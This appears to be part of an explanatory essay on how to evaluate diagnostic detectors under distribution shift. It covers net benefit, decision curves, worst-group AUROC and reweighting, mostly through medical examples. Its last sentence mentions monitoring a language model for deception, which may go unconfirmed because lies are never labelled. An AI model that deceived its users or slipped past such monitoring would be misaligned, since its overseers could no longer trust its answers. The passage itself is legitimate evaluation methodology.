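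The drift score is less useful. It is lowest for the only change in the table that a new threshold can't repair, and it is the same for an upward and a downward shift, although the upward shift causes many false alarms and the downward shift makes the clinic miss most of its patients. It also counts improvements as drift. At the threshold of 2.326, about 95% of the squared difference after the upward shift comes from the rise in TPR. Like the area under the threshold curve, the drift score depends on the scale. Converting each score x to Φ(x − 1) instead would more than double the first value, to 0.12. Roberts and colleagues do not claim that their measures are the best available, and describe the paper as a call to arms. The TPR and FPR at the threshold in use are easier to interpret.

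### The worst group

A detector can also keep its average performance while failing for some of the people it serves. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital, and for some of them it reports accuracy in the worst-performing group as the main result.

Medical studies show that a model's AUROC can vary between groups of people, which a single overall figure does not reveal. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in hospital patients with cirrhosis. Its AUROC was 0.815 overall, but 0.768 in low- and lower-middle-income countries and 0.867 in upper-middle-income ones. In *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* (2026), a model for predicting falls had an AUROC of 0.825 in the older people it was built for, 0.777 in working-age users of mental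 health services, and 0.696 in people with learning disabilities. The researchers suggest that people with learning disabilities may need a model with different inputs.

At a fixed threshold, the overall TPR can't be lower than the worst group's TPR, because it is a weighted average of the groups' TPRs. The earlier fraud detector, with a TPR of 95% on easy frauds and 40% on hard ones, will catch at least 40% of frauds however the mix changes, provided that each type stays as it was. Similarly, the overall FPR can't be higher than that of the worst group of negatives. The overall AUROC can be lower than the worst group's AUROC, because it also compares positives from one group with negatives from another. The clinic with the new scanner still has an AUROC of 0.92 on its own, so it would not stand out in a table of AUROCs by site.

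The guarantee fails for a group that nobody has identified, such as a new type of fraud. Reporting only the minimum also makes a uniform detector look uneven when the groups are small. Suppose 20 hospitals each supply 110 ill and 110 healthy patients, and the true AUROC is 0.80 everywhere. Chance alone will give the lowest of the 20 an AUROC of about 0.74 on average, and with more groups the average minimum will be lower still.

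### Performance against severity

Where no suitable groups exist, a researcher can make the shift artificially and increase it step by step. Roberts and colleagues subtract a growing amount σ from the positives' scores, recalculate the AUROC each time, and define robustness to bias as

(1 / original AUROC) × ∫ AUROC(σ) dσ

over a chosen range of σ. They do the same with random noise added to all the scores. For the Gaussian detector, subtracting σ has these effects:

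| σ | AUROC | TPR at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1% |

The TPR at the old threshold falls much faster than the AUROC and has almost halved by the second row. Both columns come from the original test scores, so computing them takes almost no extra work. But they show only how the detector would respond to a change in its scores, not how a new scanner or a milder form of the disease would change those scores, so the developer doesn't know which row to expect. The integral also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten would make the same σ almost harmless. Altering the inputs instead, for example by blurring images, avoids this dependence on scale.

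### Net benefit

When the upward shift raises both the TPR and the FPR, someone has to decide whether the detector has become better or worse. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a way to decide that accounts for clinical consequences and can use the same data as an ordinary test.

Let w be the loss from treating a healthy patient divided by the gain from treating an ill one. A doctor should then treat a patient if the odds of illness exceed w, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains. With π for prevalence, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives

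net benefit = TPR × π − FPR × (1 − π) × w.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. It is zero if nobody is treated and π − (1 − π)w if everybody is. A detector is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than both. A decision curve plots the net benefit of all three options over a range of w, since doctors and patients may disagree about which value is right.

Suppose 1% of the clinic's patients are ill and ten false alarms do as much harm as one detection does good, so that w is 0.1. Among 10,000 patients, the Gaussian detector at first catches 37 of the 100 who are ill and raises 99 false alarms. Its net benefit is 37 − 9.9, or about 27 per 10,000 patients, which is +0.0027 per patient. After the scores of both classes rise by 1, it catches 75 and raises 914 false alarms, so its net benefit is 75 − 91.4, or about −0.0016 per patient. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases,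 but after the shift the clinic would do better without the detector.

A negative value doesn't show what has gone wrong. Comparing it with the highest net benefit that any threshold could reach does.

| | AUROC | Net benefit per 10,000, old threshold | Net benefit per 10,000, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.92 | 27 | 28 |
| Both classes up by 1 | 0.92 | −16 | 28 |
| Both classes down by 1 | 0.92 | 9 | 28 |
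| Only the positives down by 1 | 0.76 | −1 | 1 |

A new threshold recovers all of the lost performance in the second and third rows but almost none of it in the last row, even though an AUROC of 0.76 seems respectable.

Whether the upward shift counts as an improvement depends heavily on w. If 50 false alarms offset the benefit of one detection, the shift raises the net benefit from 35 to 57 per 10,000. Net benefit also rises with prevalence when the detector stays the same, so two hospitals should compare their figures at a common prevalence to find out which has the better detector. The formula has no term for capacity, so a clinic that can follow up only 100 patients has to add that limit itself.

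Decision curves also reveal scores that are wrong as probabilities, because doctors act on a probability when they apply w. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) cites a comparison of two models for prostate cancer. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but its predicted risks were less accurate, so a doctor can't choose between the models by AUROC alone.

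### Polyps on CT scans

Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, argue for net benefit from their own experience. They had tested software that helps radiologists find polyps, growths that can become cancerous, on CT scans of the colon. The US Food and Drug Administration, whose approval they were seeking, required them to use the AUROC as their main result.

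Radiologists scored their confidence from 0 to 100, but they had nothing to score when they saw no polyp. The researchers had to enter zeros for these cases, so the scores combined a yes-or-no judgment with a continuous scale. Depending on the radiologist, only 15% to 47% of the 107 patients affected the shape of the curve. There were also few false alarms, with the median radiologist raising them for two patients when working without the software. All the observed points therefore lay at the left of the graph, and the researchers had to extrapolate the rest of the curve. Most of the area under the curve came from this extrapolated part, which contained no threshold that a doctor would use, and the area depended on the fitting method. For half of the radiologists, the standard methods could not fit a curve at all.

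In a second study, 16 radiologists read scans from 112 patients, half of whom had polyps, with and without the software. This time the researchers calculated

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/W) × (1 − π)/π,

where W is the number of extra false positives that one extra true positive is worth. (This is the change in Vickers and Elkin's net benefit, divided by prevalence, with w = 1/W.) They set W to 3 after consulting colleagues. The software's net benefit was 6.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1% to 9.3%. It was as good as a 6.2-point rise in sensitivity with no extra false positives.

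The measure's weakness was its dependence on W, the number of extra false positives considered acceptable to find one more cancer. Later research on screening for bowel cancer found that patients and doctors would accept 2,250, and Halligan and colleagues concluded that they had underestimated the software's benefit. Suppose the software raises sensitivity by 8 percentage points and lowers specificity by 3. Whether that counts as a net benefit can depend on the choice of W.

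| Prevalence | W | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | +7 points |
| 5% | 3 | −11 points |
| 5% | 100 | +7.4 points |

An investigator who wanted a favourable result could probably find a W that produced one. Halligan and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of values when W is uncertain, which is good advice but may not settle the question. They still prefer net benefit for tests ready for use, partly because it makes the value judgment explicit.

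### Averages over many prevalences

Each net benefit value applies to one prevalence. A company that sells a detector to many hospitals may know only that prevalence will be between, for example, 1% and 10%, and may want an average over that range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proves that the AUROC is already an average of accuracy over different prevalences, but the user does not choose those prevalences.

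The theorem assumes that the scores are correct probabilities. Express each score as t, the probability that the case would be positive if half of all cases were. Now take a random case from such a balanced population, note its t, and imagine a population with a prevalence of 1 − t. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold in that population is t itself, and the accuracy there is

(1 − t) × TPR(t) + t × (1 − FPR(t)).

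The average of this accuracy over all cases equals the AUROC. To see why, note that among balanced cases with score t, a share t are positive and a share 1 − t are negative. Multiplying by 1 − t and averaging over all cases is therefore the same as averaging over the negatives alone and halving the result. Multiplying by t does the same for the positives. The average accuracy is then

½ × (average TPR at the negatives' scores) + ½ × (average of 1 − FPR at the positives' scores).

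The first average is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. The second is the chance that a random negative scores below a random positive. Both are the AUROC, so the sum is too. (The theorem as printed halves the average accuracy. That can't be right, because a perfect detector has an accuracy of 1 at every prevalence and would then have an AUROC of 0.5.)

The detector's own scores therefore determine how much weight each prevalence gets. Hand made the same objection to the AUROC, but about costs rather than prevalences. For the two Gaussian detectors that illustrated his objection, low prevalences get the following shares of the weight.

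| Negatives and positives | AUROC | Prevalence below 10% | Prevalence below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | 0.76 | 2.4% | 0.001% |
| N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) | 0.92 | 24% | 4.9% |

The first AUROC is almost irrelevant to a hospital where fewer than 1% of patients have the disease. Comparing the two AUROCs also means comparing averages over different populations.

Flores and colleagues propose that the user choose the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, a and b, and the relative cost of the errors. Their score is the average net benefit over that range, with equal weight for equal steps in the log-odds of prevalence. Half of the weight between 0.01% and 1% then falls below about 0.1%. (Their version of net benefit rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives.)

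The average has a simple form. Suppose the errors are equally bad and a positive case has a score of s on the balanced scale. The detector classifies it correctly at every prevalence above 1 − s. If 1 − s lies between a and b, the case adds

∫ dπ / (1 − π) = log s − log(1 − b),

with π running from 1 − s to b, up to a constant factor. The user therefore adds up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, as in the standard log score, but ignores differences between scores that would lead to the same decision everywhere in the range. Unlike the AUROC, the result gets worse when the probabilities are wrong in a way that could change a decision.

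Predictions of death in intensive care from the eICU database illustrate the difference. The AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients. But the predicted risks were badly wrong for African American patients and nearly right for white patients, and at equal prevalence accuracy was lower for African American patients throughout the range. The researchers warn that the sample was too small to generalise from.

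The score assumes label shift, meaning that only prevalence changes between hospitals. Because it is calculated on the original test data, it can't show whether a new scanner degrades performance. The user must also know the cost ratio. The score can be averaged over uncertain costs as well, but Flores and colleagues say the resulting formulas are hard to interpret and slow to compute.

### Estimating the AUROC without new diagnoses

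If the score distributions within each class have changed, all of these measures need diagnoses from the new population, and these may arrive months later. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, showed how to estimate the new AUROC from the old diagnoses and the new patients' characteristics. One of their three methods gives each old patient a weight w, equal to how common such patients are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. The estimate is

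AUROC = Σ wᵢ wⱼ [sᵢ > sⱼ] / Σ wᵢ wⱼ,

where i runs over the old positives, j over the old negatives, and the bracket is 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example of two towns, the low-risk and high-risk groups each make up 40% of people in the first town and 10% in the second, and the medium group makes up the rest. A sample of 1,000 people from the first town gives these numbers:

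| Group | Weight | Ill, before and after weighting | Healthy, before and after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 40 → 10 | 360 → 90 |
| Medium | 4 | 100 → 400 | 100 → 400 |
| High | 0.25 | 360 → 90 | 40 → 10 |

Reweighting lowers the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.64, which is the correct value for the second town if each group's risk is the same in both towns. The model-based ROC curve also gives 0.64, but it relies on the model's predicted risks. Reweighting uses the first town's actual diagnoses, so it works even if the model's predictions are wrong.

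Reweighting requires that the risk for a given kind of patient be the same in both populations. If the risks differ in the second town, as in the earlier variant with an actual AUROC of 0.61, reweighting will still give 0.64. Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues, in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, point out that nobody can test this assumption without new diagnoses, and suggest calculating how much the estimate would change if the assumption were false.

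The two populations must also overlap, meaning that every kind of patient in the new population must have had some chance of appearing in the old data. Data from a town with people aged 20 to 90 can be weighted to represent a clinic with patients aged 60 to 65, but the clinic's data can't be weighted to represent the town because they include no 30-year-olds. Li's group transported a lung cancer model from a US screening trial to a national health survey. The trial enrolled only current and former heavy smokers, so its data can't support an estimate for people who never smoked.

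Weak overlap is also a problem, because it reduces the effective sample size. In the two-town example, the unequal weights make the 1,000 people about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw². If the medium group had made up only 1% of the first town, with the rest split evenly, ten people would have had to represent 80% of the second town, and the effective sample size would have been about 16.

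With many characteristics, the researcher also has to estimate the weights, which is a second source of error. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that the method can perform poorly when the weights are badly estimated. In simulations for *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues got unbiased results only when the models of the weights were flexible and the populations overlapped. When they reweighted 12 datasets used to test eight models for blood clots in deep veins, the AUROC-type measures varied less between datasets, so case mix accounted for part of the original variation.

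Hospitals often can't share patients' records, so Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Estimation, Generalization, and Comparison*, propose a method that needs only summaries of the new population, such as the average and spread of age. It chooses the most even weights that make the old sample match those summaries. A second method combines weighting with a model of how the test result depends on patients' characteristics and disease, and gives a consistent estimate if either part is right. This method needs individual records from the new population, including diagnoses but not test results. They recommend reweighting different studies to one common population before comparing their AUROCs, which would partly address the complaint that Swets's single scale mixed easy and hard samples.

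Researchers can also reweight the TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) does so with data from several studies and estimates the best threshold for the new population. Reweighting can reveal an operating-point failure caused by a change in patients before the new patients have been diagnosed, but not one caused by a change in equipment. If the weights reflect only age and sex, the new scanner doesn't affect them, and the reweighted FPR will still be 1% when the realised FPR is 9.2%.

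### The reply in favour of AUROC

AUROC can be calculated without agreeing on costs, prevalence or thresholds, which is an advantage when these are unknown. A researcher who has just found a new blood marker can't say who will use it or for what, so any estimate of net benefit would rest on guesses. Halligan and colleagues accept this and consider AUROC most useful in the early stages of testing. Verbakel and colleagues also recommend it as a measure of ranking, alongside the TPR and FPR at relevant thresholds.

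Users can also reset a threshold. After the upward shift, the detector has a net benefit of −16 per 10,000 at its old threshold, and a clinic that checked only this figure might discard it. But its AUROC of 0.92 on the new patients suggests it is worth repairing, and a new threshold restores its full value. On this view, using a measure that reacts to a badly placed threshold means blaming the detector for a fault in how people use it.

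That defence depends on how soon labelled data arrive. The clinic can discover the false alarms quickly, because about 46 of the first 500 healthy patients will trigger one instead of the expected five. Confirming that the ranking is still good takes longer, since at a prevalence of 1% the clinic must diagnose about 10,000 patients to find 100 ill ones. A team that monitors a language model for deception may never be able to confirm it, because in ordinary use nobody tells them which answers were lies.
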